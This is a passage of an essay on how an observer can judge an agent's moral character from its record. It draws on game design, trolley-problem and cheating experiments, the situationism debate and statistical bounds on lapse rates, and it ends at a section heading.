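Researchers who study games distinguish true moral dilemmas, which have moral reasons on both sides, from temptations, in which one option is plainly wrong but brings a greater reward. In *BioShock*, the player can gain power by killing half-mutant children instead of curing them. Deslongchamps-Gagnon reports that these researchers have criticised the game for requiring little moral judgement. They prefer dilemmas like one in *Fallout 3*, in which a man who has turned into a tree begs to die, although his presence keeps the land fertile for the people around him. The player gains and loses nothing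 by either choice.

The tree-man case shows how a player reasons about a hard question when they have nothing to lose by their answer, while a temptation shows whether they will do what is plainly right even when it means losing something. X's bribes are mostly temptations, so they are better evidence about honesty than about practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for.

### Announced choices and routine ones

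The observer also has to decide whether X should know that a choice is a moral one. *Papers, Please and the Systemic Approach to Engaging Ethical Expertise in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and Staines, 2016) compares two ways of designing moral choices. In the scripted approach, a writer composes each dilemma, and the player usually picks from two to four options. In the systemic approach, the game's general rules produce many small decisions, and moral questions emerge from them. *Papers, Please* is mainly systemic. The player processes up to three or four hundred travellers in a full game, and almost every decision is whether to admit, refuse or detain someone.

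Scripts give the observer more control. The observer can present every agent with the same case and change one detail at a time, as the logbook test requires. A writer can also follow a test of honesty with one of courage, and create characters the player cares about.

The drawback of a list of options is that the player can see there is something to decide. Casas-Roma, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Simulated Morality Systems*, point out that games with moral choices usually make clear in advance which options are good and which are bad. A player who would never have noticed the problem can then pick the good option from the list. The player also needs no perseverance, since one click carries out the decision.

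In a systemic game, the player has to notice the problem unaided. After a terrorist attack in *Papers, Please*, the border post gets a scanner for finding hidden weapons. The player can also use it when a traveller's face doesn't seem to match the sex in their passport, and it shows the traveller naked. Formosa and colleagues explain that the game never presents this as a moral choice and penalises the player for admitting such a traveller. A player who hesitates to use the scanner has seen for themselves that the traveller's privacy matters. Acting on a judgement also takes more effort. A player who thinks wanted criminals belong in custody still has to check each face carefully, under time pressure, for days.

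The rules also vary the difficulty without a writer's help. Rent, food and heating cost $50 a night at first, and each correct decision earns $5, so an officer must judge ten travellers correctly to cover one night. The officer loses only the earnings on the first two mistakes, but later ones bring rising fines. Admitting a woman without papers so that she can join her husband is therefore cheap for an officer with a clean record and expensive for one who has already made several exceptions. An observer could see how much money X is willing to give up to show mercy.

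On the other hand, it is harder to tell why the player did something. An officer who admits a wanted criminal may have taken a bribe or may have missed the photograph. Formosa and colleagues also warn of "ethical fading", in which players concentrate on running the system well and stop noticing the moral side of what they do. Some players never meant to consider it. One record-holder, trying to finish the game as fast as possible, chose whom to approve so as to get through the most travellers in a day, so that player's refusals are not evidence of callousness.

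A systemic game can even make fair treatment impossible. Suppose X decides to admit everyone who is joining a husband or wife. On some days, more of these people will arrive than X's family can afford, so X will have to turn some away. X's choices would then look like favouritism in the log, even though X followed the rule whenever the family could afford it. The decisions are also very similar, so even hundreds of them show how X acts in only a narrow range of situations.

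Vishwanath and colleagues favour systemic games for training artificial agents, but combining the two approaches seems better for judging an agent. *Papers, Please* mixes random travellers with scripted ones, such as a man with valid papers who begs the officer to admit his wife, who has none. An observer could similarly scatter the four kinds of logbook case among several hundred ordinary entries. X would meet them as part of a day's work, and the observer could still compare X's responses.

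### Hypothetical answers and real conduct

It would be much easier to describe the cases and ask X what X would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment on how well such answers predict conduct. Students first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone for the greater good in ten hypothetical dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to an electric-shock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. In fact, no mouse received a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the cages and said what they would do.

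Of the students who only read about the mice, 34% said they would not press the button, while only 16% of those in the laboratory did not press it. The earlier ratings predicted what students said they would do, with each extra point of approval for sacrifice, on a five-point scale, multiplying the odds of choosing to press by 2.14. In the laboratory, each point multiplied the odds by 1.35, an effect that could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.41). But students who approved more of sacrifice had fewer doubts about their laboratory decision and felt less uncomfortable making it.

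The students may not have fully believed that the laboratory choice was real. Afterwards, they told Bostyn and colleagues that they had been, on average, 55% sure no shock would come. However, most had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

Evans and Brandt found a more serious weakness. The ratings significantly predicted one group's choices but not the other's, but this doesn't establish that the two relationships differ. When Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the correction and said the experiment had been too small for that test. So the experiment is good evidence that people choose differently when a choice seems real, but it leaves open how well a person's hypothetical answers predict what that person will do.

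*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a later, larger experiment by Bostyn and other researchers, with human volunteers and real shocks. Each of 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what participants did. In an essay for general readers, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Hypothetical answers are therefore some evidence of how people act, but weak evidence about any one person.

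Dilemmas may work better when researchers separate the values in each one and observe people many times. Gawronski and Ng describe a 2022 study that did both. Participants answered 44 dilemmas (11 stories in four versions each), then tried to predict 70 coin flips and reported how many they had got right. They could lie about every flip. In the first experiment, the three best scorers would each win $50. In the second, every correct prediction would earn ten cents for a charity.

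In both experiments, people who paid more attention to moral norms in the dilemmas cheated less. The researchers expected people who cared more about consequences to cheat more for charity, but found no support for this. The link between norms and cheating is striking because the dilemmas were about harming and helping people, not lying. But the coin task is a poor way to identify individual liars. Honest people would guess 35 right on average, but about one in fifty would get 44 or more.

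None of these experiments involved bribes. The closest is an earlier one by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. If officers behave the same way, a questionnaire will make them look less corruptible than they are at the counter.

When a real dilemma is repeated, the consequences of the first choice can also affect the second. In the experiment with human volunteers, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mainly to share the pain more fairly, and Bostyn says the first choice did not help predict the second. Some of the volunteers had already suffered by then, so a participant who cared about fairness throughout could have good reason to choose differently.

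## How consistent people are across moral situations

Refusing bribes is a good reason to call someone a just person only if people have traits that carry over from one kind of situation to another. Some philosophers concluded from early psychological tests that most people have no such traits. Some recent studies have found much more consistency, mostly by comparing similar situations.

### Honesty tests on ten thousand children

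Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first large study in 1928. As Croom (2014) explains in *Vindicating virtue*, they gave 33 tests of honesty, altruism and self-control to 10,865 American children aged 8 to 16. The tests took place in classrooms, at home, at play and in athletics. In some of the classroom tests, children marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers.

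Hartshorne and May then compared the children's results on different tests. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.20, where 0 would mean that the results were unrelated and 1 would mean that a child's result on one test fully determined the result on the other. Croom gives 0.23 for altruism, but other writers quote that figure for honesty.

A correlation of 0.20 makes one test a poor guide to what a particular child will do on another. Suppose half the children cheat on a spelling test and half cheat at a party game. Of those who cheated at spelling, 60% would also cheat at the game, but so would 40% of those who didn't. Knowing the spelling results would raise a teacher's accuracy in predicting who cheats at the game from 50% to 60%.

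The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Croom quotes, takes this to show that someone who doesn't steal may still cheat, which undermines broad labels like "honest". But *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, argues that people who call someone conscientious usually mean how that person acts over the long run, not on one occasion. Averages over many acts are easier to predict than single acts, so a low correlation between two tests doesn't rule out a trait.

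The children's ages matter too. Aristotle thinks that people acquire virtues through long practice, so he would hardly be surprised that ten-year-olds lacked them.

Because correlations compare people with each other, a high correlation across situations would show that some people are more honest than others, but not that any of them is honest. If every child in a school cheated more at home than in class, but the children who cheated most in one setting also cheated most in the other, the correlation would be high even though no child was reliably honest.

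### The experiments behind situationism

The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman rely mainly on later experiments, most of them on adults. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), Doris imagines two people, Jeff and Nina, leaving a phone booth in a shopping plaza just as a woman drops a folder full of papers. Jeff spends his time scheming about real estate, and Nina is a political activist who takes in stray cats. Most people would expect Nina to help and Jeff to walk on.

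The psychologists Isen and Levin staged this scene in 1972 in shopping malls in San Francisco and Philadelphia. They left a dime in the phone's coin return slot for some callers but not others. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing. Doris concludes that Jeff would probably help if he found a dime, and that Nina very probably wouldn't help if she found nothing.

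Whether a person found a dime was random, so the two groups should have been similar in character. If the same percentages held for people in general, 88% would help after finding a dime and 4% without finding one. At least 84% of people would then help only if they found a dime.

In the "Lady in Distress" experiment of 1969, participants heard a crash in the next room, then a woman screaming as if a bookcase had fallen on her. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

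Darley and Batson (1973) sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. Some of the talks were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, notes that the main factor was lateness, not recent study of the parable.

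The best-known experiments are Stanley Milgram's. An experimenter told participants to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know this. In the version philosophers discuss most, the man screamed in agony and demanded to be let out when the shocks reached 270 volts. At least 270 volts was given by 80% of participants, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In another version, two authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one step later.

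The situationist argument from these results has three steps:

1. If most people had virtues and vices that showed themselves in widely different situations, psychologists would find most people acting accordingly in well-designed experiments.
2. Psychologists find instead that small changes in a situation greatly alter what most people do.
3. So most people do not have such virtues and vices.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the problem is that participants responded to the wrong things, not simply that many behaved badly. Most of them helped when they had found a dime or were alone. A compassionate person would not need a dime to notice that someone needed help, and would not ignore a man's screams because an experimenter told them to carry on.

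Harman suggests that there may be no such thing as character. Doris is more cautious and accepts that a few people may be virtuous or vicious, but he claims that differences in people's behaviour usually owe more to their situations than to their characters. He thinks the safest way to predict what someone will do in a new situation is usually to ask what most people do in it. If he is right, an observer who wanted to know whether X would fake an accident report should first find out how often other officers fake them, and might learn little more by studying X.

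Doris also denies that good traits usually go together. He expects the same person to be honest in some situations and dishonest in others, often without any pattern that a word like "honest" would describe.

### Weak points in the evidence

Researchers have had trouble replicating the dime study, and 41 people is a small sample for such a dramatic result. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. It also reports serious doubts about the Zimbardo prison experiment, another study situationists cite, in which students played guards and prisoners.

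Losing the dime study would weaken the argument more than losing one of the others, because a dime is plainly trivial, while the other experiments involve pressures that are easier to take seriously. A seminarian who is late has people waiting for him, and a stranger who sits calmly through a scream gives some reason to think that nothing is wrong. These pressures don't excuse everyone who failed to help, but they make it less clear that insignificant details controlled people's conduct.

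Real emergencies may also differ from staged ones. Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined 219 security camera recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 7% in "Lady in Distress", because it is the share of incidents in which anyone intervened rather than the share of people who did. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing.

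A more basic limit of the experiments is that Isen and Levin, Darley and Batson, and Milgram observed each participant in just one situation. They could compare groups, but they couldn't find out, for example, whether the few seminarians who stopped while running late would also have helped at home or returned a lost wallet. An observer would most want to know about those people if X's record were unusually good.

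### Rare virtues and competing ones

Many defenders of Aristotle accept that most people lack the virtues but deny that this is a problem for his theory, because a theory of what people should be like can be correct even if few people are like that. Aristotle himself says that most people obey fear rather than shame and avoid bad actions because of the penalties.

This reply protects virtue ethics, but it makes the observer's task harder. If few officers are just, most of those who have refused twenty bribes may have done so for reasons other than justice. In his later work, Doris also concludes that an ethics built on virtues has little relevance for the many people who will never have them.

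Other philosophers think the participants did have virtues, but that one outweighed another. In Milgram's laboratory, people may have been compassionate but also thought, perhaps wrongly, that they ought to obey. In "Lady in Distress", they may have trusted the stranger's judgement. This explanation works less well for the dime study, since it is hard to say what virtue would stop someone who hadn't found a dime from picking up papers.

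The reply also lets an observer excuse any choice X makes. If X takes a bribe, the observer can always suppose that love of family outweighed honesty. To make the claim testable, the observer would have to say which virtue was competing with honesty and predict what X would do without that competition. If X still took bribes when the family had plenty of money, love of family would no longer explain it.

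The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver give a less flattering explanation of why people failed to act. They think the participants were confused and afraid of embarrassment, and that people underestimate how strongly this fear affects them. On their view, people's beliefs and feelings still explain what they do, so situations don't determine behavior directly. But someone who doesn't help a screaming woman because they might look foolish is hardly brave, and Sabini and Silver accept that morally irrelevant details influence people.

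### Consistency as the agent sees it

The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argues that situationists have misunderstood what a virtue is. She describes virtues as dispositions to respond appropriately in judgement, feeling and action, guided by practical wisdom. An agent's conduct should therefore be consistent when judged by the agent's own goals, values and plans, though it may look erratic to someone who doesn't know what those are.

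Suppose X searches some travellers' bags but not others'. An observer who sorts the searches by nationality, time of day and size of bag finds no pattern. X explains that travellers get searched if their answer changes when X repeats a question. As with the expired permits, the record left out the fact that explained the choices.

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda describe personality as a set of if-then patterns, each linking a situation to what the person tends to do in it. At a summer camp, Mischel and his colleagues recorded how aggressively children behaved when another child teased them, when another child approached them and when an adult warned them. One boy might rarely say anything aggressive when teased, while another might do so often. Each child's behaviour changed from one situation to the next, but the pattern of changes could be stable and characteristic of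 that child.

Mischel and Shoda define the "if" by what the situation means to the person. A man may become defensive at both a bowling alley and the office because he thinks people are criticising him. A researcher who recorded only the location would miss what the two occasions had in common.

This approach is risky because, with enough ingenuity, someone can describe almost any conduct in a way that makes it look consistent. An observer can guard against this by working out X's policy from half of the searches and using it to predict the other half. If X's explanation is true, the travellers X searched in the second half should also be the ones who changed their answers.

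Even a pattern that passes this test need not be a virtue. A child who hits people whenever they tease him is predictable, but he may not hit people in other situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore points out that Doris and Harman could accept much of this model and still deny that most people are virtuous. Some psychologists think the model mostly gives technical names to the beliefs, desires and goals that people already use to explain each other.

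Doris also objects to philosophers who, like McDowell, locate virtue in how a person sees a situation. They can say that the hurried seminarians saw what compassion required and then failed to act on it. But Doris thinks people would find it strange to praise someone on these grounds, and imagines an epitaph: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely".

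### Narrow traits, mixed traits and averages

Even if most people lack the traditional virtues, something must still make them differ from each other. Doris thinks it is local traits, which can be extremely narrow. Someone might reliably pick up a stranger's papers after finding a dime, but reliably walk past otherwise. An observer with a full list of a person's local traits could predict that person's behaviour quite well, but the list might include both honesty about cash and dishonesty about working hours.

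Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Lack of Character* objects that Doris never makes clear what counts as one situation, which leaves it unclear how narrow a local trait is. If mood or hurry can change how people treat strangers, it can presumably change how they treat friends too, so "loyal to friends" may be too broad to be a local trait. But if every change of mood creates a new situation, local traits become too narrow to predict anything. "Refuses bribes at the counter" has the same problem, since X might behave differently at the end of a long shift.

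The philosopher Christian Miller thinks most people have traits that are global but mixed, with some good parts and some bad ones. For example, a person might be truthful in almost every situation but disposed to lie whenever the truth would be embarrassing. This trait would be global because it would appear at work, at home and among friends. But the person would be too willing to lie for the trait to count as honesty, and too truthful for it to count as dishonesty.

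In diary studies published in 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson asked people to describe their current behaviour several times a day for about two weeks. A typical person's behaviour covered most of the range between, for example, very quiet and very talkative, but each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next. Fleeson concluded that a trait is a distribution of momentary behaviour, with a stable average and a typical spread around it.

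Suppose an observer rates two officers' truthfulness each day on a scale from 1 to 7. One officer averages 5.5 and the other 4.5, and both usually score within a point of their average. If their good and bad days are unrelated, the less truthful officer will score higher on about one day in four. An observer who saw them only on such a day would rank them in the wrong order, even though the difference between them was real and lasting.

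Officers with the same average could differ greatly on their worst days, and for honesty those days may matter most, so a stable average is not a virtue. An observer would expect different things from X under each of the three accounts.

| Account | What might be true of X | What an observer should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Local traits (Doris) | X is honest about cash at the counter | X refuses bribes, but may pad expense claims |
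| Mixed traits (Miller) | X is truthful unless the truth is embarrassing | X refuses bribes and files honest claims, but hides mistakes everywhere |
| Stable averages (Fleeson) | X is more honest than most people, with good and bad days | X has occasional lapses, about as often in one month as in the next |

### Lying for money three times

For a long time, few psychologists tested these accounts by observing the same people's moral conduct repeatedly. In *A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view*, Meindl and colleagues (2015) suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject because they still doubted that moral traits were robust.

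In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) gave 1,916 people from varied backgrounds up to three chances to lie for gain, as much as three years apart. They used a coin toss, a lottery and a guessing task called the mind game. According to VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*, participants in the mind game wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number on a screen and said whether the two matched. Nobody else could see what they had written. Thielmann and colleagues also varied the size of the reward and whether it was money or a chance to avoid tedious work.

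Because lying is private in these tasks, researchers can't tell whether any particular person lied. But they can estimate how many people did, and how often the same people lied again. Suppose 30% of people will lie in any given round if it pays. About 39% will then report a match: the 30% who would lie, plus the one in eight of the others who match by luck. If everyone plays twice and the same people are willing to lie both times, about 31% will report a match both times. If lying the first time is unrelated to lying the second time, about 15% will.

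Thielmann and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model and found strong consistency in most of their comparisons, even though the tasks, rewards and dates all changed. This is good evidence against the idea that dishonesty depends almost entirely on the situation. People who scored high on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes fairness and a lack of greed, were less likely to lie repeatedly. Thielmann nevertheless warns in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025) that people should be careful about generalising from one situation to another and that no prediction is perfect.

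A smaller study found much less consistency. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, tested 63 students, nearly all from a sports science institute, on three tasks that paid a few cents for each success. The students looked for differences between pairs of pictures, half of which were secretly identical. They also counted how many balls they threw into a bucket and timed how long they could hold themselves up on a bar. They believed they were alone for the last two tasks, but a hidden camera recorded their actual results.

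Eight students were honest in all three tasks, 28 cheated in one, 17 in two and 10 in all three. Leisge and colleagues conclude that dishonesty was relatively stable, because the amount of variation within each person was not significantly above a low threshold they had chosen. But failing to show that people vary is not the same as showing that they are consistent. If cheating in one task had been unrelated to cheating in the others, about 16 students would have behaved the same way in all three by chance. In fact, 18 did. (The paper's totals for each task add up to 103 instances of cheating and its totals for each person to only 92, but both sets of figures give about 16.)

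The model that Leisge and colleagues fitted to the amount of cheating suggests a similar conclusion. Differences between people accounted for about 24% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.24 between one task and another. That is close to what Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren. But the study had only 63 students, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Some of the students classed as cheats may also have made honest mistakes, since claiming one extra hit or one extra second was enough to be classed as one.

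### Recordings of everyday conduct

*Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015) examined how people treat each other on ordinary weekends, rather than in laboratory tasks, which give them unusual opportunities to behave badly. Doris had previously argued that people typically lack character. The 186 participants carried a small device that recorded 30 or 50 seconds of sound, typically every 9 to 18 minutes. For each recording in which the participant spoke, three assistants noted 14 kinds of behaviour, including apologising, showing sympathy, bragging and blaming.

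People differed a great deal in how often they expressed gratitude. On average, they did so in 3.2% of the recordings in which they spoke, but one person did so in 17.5%, and 16 people never did.

Two of the groups wore the recorder on two weekends. Among 73 adults in a meditation trial, the average correlation between the same behaviour on the two weekends, about ten weeks apart, was 0.52. Among 11 patients with arthritis, it was 0.47 over four weeks. For comparison, the researchers measured how often people used morally neutral words such as articles and prepositions, expecting this to be very stable. These correlations were lower, at 0.45 in the meditation trial and 0.26 among the patients with arthritis.

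The averages hide large differences between behaviours. In the meditation group, the correlation was 0.84 for apologising and 0.78 for complaining, but only 0.05 for gratitude and 0.01 for bragging. Some of the high figures may be misleading. The correlation for offering help was 0.83, although the three assistants often disagreed about what counted as help. The same assistants coded both weekends for each participant, so some of this stability may have come from their own coding habits.

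Bollich and colleagues also compared different behaviours with each other and found an average absolute correlation of 0.26. This average ignores whether each correlation was positive or negative, so it doesn't measure how far good behaviours go together. It does suggest that someone who apologises often may not be especially sympathetic or slow to blame. A person's behaviour last month is therefore a better guide to the same behaviour this month than to a different one.

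The recordings are also limited as a test of character because they can't capture silent acts such as cheating, rare acts such as rescues, or the reasons behind what people say. Bollich and colleagues point out that people may have behaved consistently because their circumstances stayed the same. Someone who spends every weekend with a difficult relative may complain every weekend, but might stop if the relative moved away.

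### Why the old and new results can both be true

Thielmann attributes the disagreement with earlier research to the choice of situations. Earlier researchers compared very different situations, whereas her team compared three with the same structure. The game or the reward changed, but a person could always gain by telling a lie that nobody could detect. Hartshorne and May, for example, compared children's conduct across classrooms, homes, games and athletics, where the temptations, the people present and the risk of discovery could all differ.

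A person can have a fairly stable tendency to lie when it is safe and profitable without being equally dishonest in every situation. This tendency is broader than Doris's example of helping after finding a dime, because it persists across different tasks and over several years, but it is narrower than general dishonesty. Whether it counts as local or global depends on how one divides situations into kinds, which Doris leaves unclear.

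Similar structure may not be enough, though. All three tasks in the study by Leisge and colleagues also let students earn money by exaggerating, yet the students were not very consistent. The sample may have been too small to show a stronger relationship. Or a sports student who would never lie about spotting differences in pictures might care much more about seeming strong. The tasks would then have looked alike to the researchers but not to the student, as Mischel and Shoda's model would predict.

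Another reason the experiments with the dime and the hurried seminarians are compatible with stable differences between people is that a situation can change how everyone behaves without changing who behaves better. Ana and Ben, the two imaginary officers who differed in honesty, both took the bribe that was harder to refuse far more often than the easier one. A situationist comparing the two bribes would find that the situation made a large difference to both officers, while a personality psychologist comparing the officers would find that Ana was more honest each time.

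Both would be right, but neither finding would show that Ana is honest, since she still takes the harder bribe more than a quarter of the time. The evidence for stable differences between people is therefore stronger than the evidence for widespread virtue.

In predicting what X will do, the similarity between situations matters as well as the number of past refusals. Unlike bribes at the counter, overtime claims go unchecked and involve no traveller asking for a favour, so X's refusals are weak evidence that X will fill in the claims accurately. They are even weaker evidence that X would own up to a mistake for which the inspector was about to punish someone else.

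## How many responses are enough, and how varied they must be

X's twenty refusals make the higher rates of bribe-taking very unlikely, and we can calculate which ones. They don't prove that X never takes bribes, since an officer who occasionally takes one could easily refuse twenty in a row.

### What a spotless record rules out

Suppose X accepts each bribe with probability *q*, whatever happened with the others. The probability that X refuses *n* bribes in a row is then $(1-q)^n$. If X took half of all bribes, a run of twenty refusals would happen about once in a million times, so we can dismiss that possibility. If X took one bribe in a hundred, it would happen 82% of the time, so we can't dismiss that one. Statisticians usually draw the line at the lapse rate that would produce a spotless record only 5% of the time:

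$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent refuses every bribe it is offered, the 95% upper bound on its rate of taking bribes is the highest rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time. This bound is about 14% after 20 refusals and 1% after 300. A record of 20 refusals is therefore compatible with taking one bribe in eight.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warn that a later patient could still die. For series of more than 30 cases, they recommend dividing 3 by the number of cases to estimate the highest plausible death rate. By this rule, an observer would need about 3,000 refusals to show that X takes fewer than one bribe in a thousand, and X might not be offered that many bribes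 before retiring.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. X's decisions may not be independent. Suppose X decides each morning whether to take bribes that day, then treats all ten offers the same way. Three hundred refusals over thirty days would then amount to only thirty separate decisions, and the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%. The probability that X accepts may also vary with the size of the bribe. If only one offer in fifty is large enough to tempt X, there is a two-in-three chance that none of the first twenty offers is that large.

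The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that X takes fewer than 14% of bribes, because that chance depends partly on how common corruption is among officers, which the calculation leaves out.

### Starting from how common honesty is

Bayes' rule takes this into account. Suppose 10% of officers are honest and refuse 98% of bribes, while the rest refuse 70%. After ten refusals, the probability that X is honest is:

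$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.98^{10}}{0.1 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.70^{10}} \approx 0.76$$

An honest officer is 1.4 times as likely as one of the others to refuse a bribe, so each refusal multiplies the odds that X is honest by 1.4. The others are 15 times as likely as an honest officer to accept one, so a single acceptance cancels about eight refusals. If X had refused nine bribes and accepted one, the probability that X is honest would be 13%, hardly higher than before the observer saw anything.

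The result also depends on the share of officers assumed to be honest at the start. If 1% were honest, ten refusals would raise the probability that the officer is honest to 23%. If half were honest, ten refusals would raise it to 97%. An observer who agrees with Aristotle's defenders that virtue is rare therefore needs a longer record than one who thinks it is common.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet should use everything they know. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with. Priors that supposedly contain no information can lead to conflicting estimates, so leaving such assumptions out may not be more objective. For example, if we start by treating every lapse rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance that X takes the twenty-first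 bribe is 4.5%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is 2.4%.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that using the 95% bound to be cautious can backfire, and write that "It is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose a supervisor wants the more honest of two officers for night duty, and X's colleague has taken 30 of 300 bribes, a rate of 10%. A supervisor who treated X's bound of 14% as X's actual lapse rate would choose the colleague.

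These calculations assume that honest officers act differently from the others in the cases the observer sees. If the others also refuse 98% of bribes when someone is watching, a watched refusal is equally likely from either group, so any number of watched refusals would leave the probability of honesty at 10%.

A real border post would probably have several kinds of officer. Suppose 10% are honest and refuse 98% of bribes at the counter, 10% are corrupt but cautious enough to refuse just as many there, and 80% are careless and refuse 70%. A long run of refusals would rule out the careless officers but could not separate the honest from the cautious. The probability that X is honest would approach 50% and stay there until the observer found a situation in which cautious officers behave differently from honest ones.

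### Why averages predict better than single acts

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that a large enough set of observations can be informative even though individual tests of honesty correlate weakly with each other, at about .2 in Hartshorne and May's study of schoolchildren. *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, by the philosopher Peter Vranas (2009), quotes Epstein's comparison with intelligence tests, where the answer to one question does not predict the answer to another very well, but the total score on twenty questions predicts the total on twenty others.

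Epstein's remedy is aggregation, or averaging many observations so that chance influences on individual ones cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much this improves reliability.

Suppose officers' honesty scores in any two situations correlate at *r*, and the scores in each situation have a variance of 1. An observer averages each officer's scores over *K* situations, then does the same with *K* other situations. The covariance of the two averages is still *r*, but the variance of each average falls to $[1 + (K-1)r]/K$, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the averages:

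$$r_{\text{averages}} = \frac{Kr}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

With *r* = .2 and *K* = 16, the formula gives 3.2 divided by 4, or .80. If its assumptions hold, an observer who has seen officers in sixteen situations can predict quite well which officers will be more honest, on average, over sixteen more.

Predicting a single choice is much harder. A related formula from Vranas, applied to the same figures, gives a correlation of only .40 between an average and behaviour in one new situation, and averaging more observations could never raise it above .45. So even a long record would be a poor guide to what X will do on the one night a smuggler offers a year's salary.

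### Why more of the same is not enough

Vranas objects that Epstein's reasoning is circular. Averaging many measurements of a table made with a poor ruler gives a figure close to its length, because the length is the same each time. But critics of global traits deny that a person's honesty is the same in every situation. If someone is honest at the counter and dishonest about overtime, averaging won't reveal a single level of honesty behind both.

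The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that every pair of situations correlates equally, which Vranas thinks is often false. Two tests of honesty at school are probably more alike than a test at school and one at a party. Suppose situations correlate at .3 within each of these settings but only .1 between them. The correlation between a person's average at school and the same person's average at parties is then:

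$$r_{\text{averages}} = \frac{K r_{\text{between}}}{1 + (K-1)\, r_{\text{within}}}$$

As *K* grows, this approaches .1 divided by .3, or one third, and it can never go higher.

| Situations in each average | All pairs correlate at .2 | Two settings: .3 within, .1 between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .10 |
| 4 | .50 | .21 |
| 16 | .80 | .29 |
| 100 | .96 | .33 |

An observer who can test X only a limited number of times should therefore spread the tests across settings. We can use the same correlations to see how much this helps. They would arise if 10% of the variation in officers' scores came from general differences in honesty, 20% from how honest each officer is in a particular setting, and 70% from accidents of the single case. If the observer divides *n* cases equally among *m* settings, the average correlates with general honesty at:

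$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.2/m + 0.7/n}}$$

Sixteen cases at the counter give a correlation of .54. Sixteen cases spread over four settings give .72, and one case in each of sixteen settings gives .80. An unlimited number of cases at the counter would give only .58, slightly less than the .60 from one case in each of five settings.

The exact numbers depend on Vranas's invented correlations and on choosing the settings at random. An observer could do this by listing every setting where X could gain by dishonesty, including overtime claims, sick leave and the store of confiscated goods, and then picking some by lot. Otherwise the observer would be tempted to choose the settings that are easiest to watch, such as the counter and the logbook.

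The zero-lapse bound also applies to settings. If X proves honest in five settings chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of settings in which X is dishonest is 45%. With twenty settings, the bound falls to 14%. Repetition within each setting is still useful, because one accurate overtime claim doesn't establish that X usually files accurate ones.

The observer should also keep the results for each setting separate. An officer who refuses every bribe but pads every overtime claim could have the same average as one who is honest half the time in both settings, although a supervisor would want to treat them very differently.

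### Vranas's argument against judging overall character

Vranas thinks that the lack of evidence from varied situations undermines almost every judgement that someone is a good or bad person. He calls an act deplorable if it is seriously blameworthy and admirable if it is highly praiseworthy, which requires going beyond duty. His argument has three premises:

1. Most people are *fragmented*, meaning that they do or would behave deplorably in many situations of various kinds and admirably in many others.
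2. What we know about a particular person almost never makes much difference to the probability that this person is fragmented.
3. A fragmented person is *indeterminate*, which means neither good, nor bad, nor in between.

If all three are true, then for almost anyone we know, we should think it unlikely that the person is good, bad or in between. Vranas compares this to a lottery in which most tickets lose. Knowing that your ticket has an even number doesn't change its odds, so you aren't justified in believing it will win, even if it does.

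A person can be fragmented without ever having done anything deplorable, because the definition includes what they would do in situations they never face. So X could be fragmented even with a perfect record so far.

### Whether most people are fragmented

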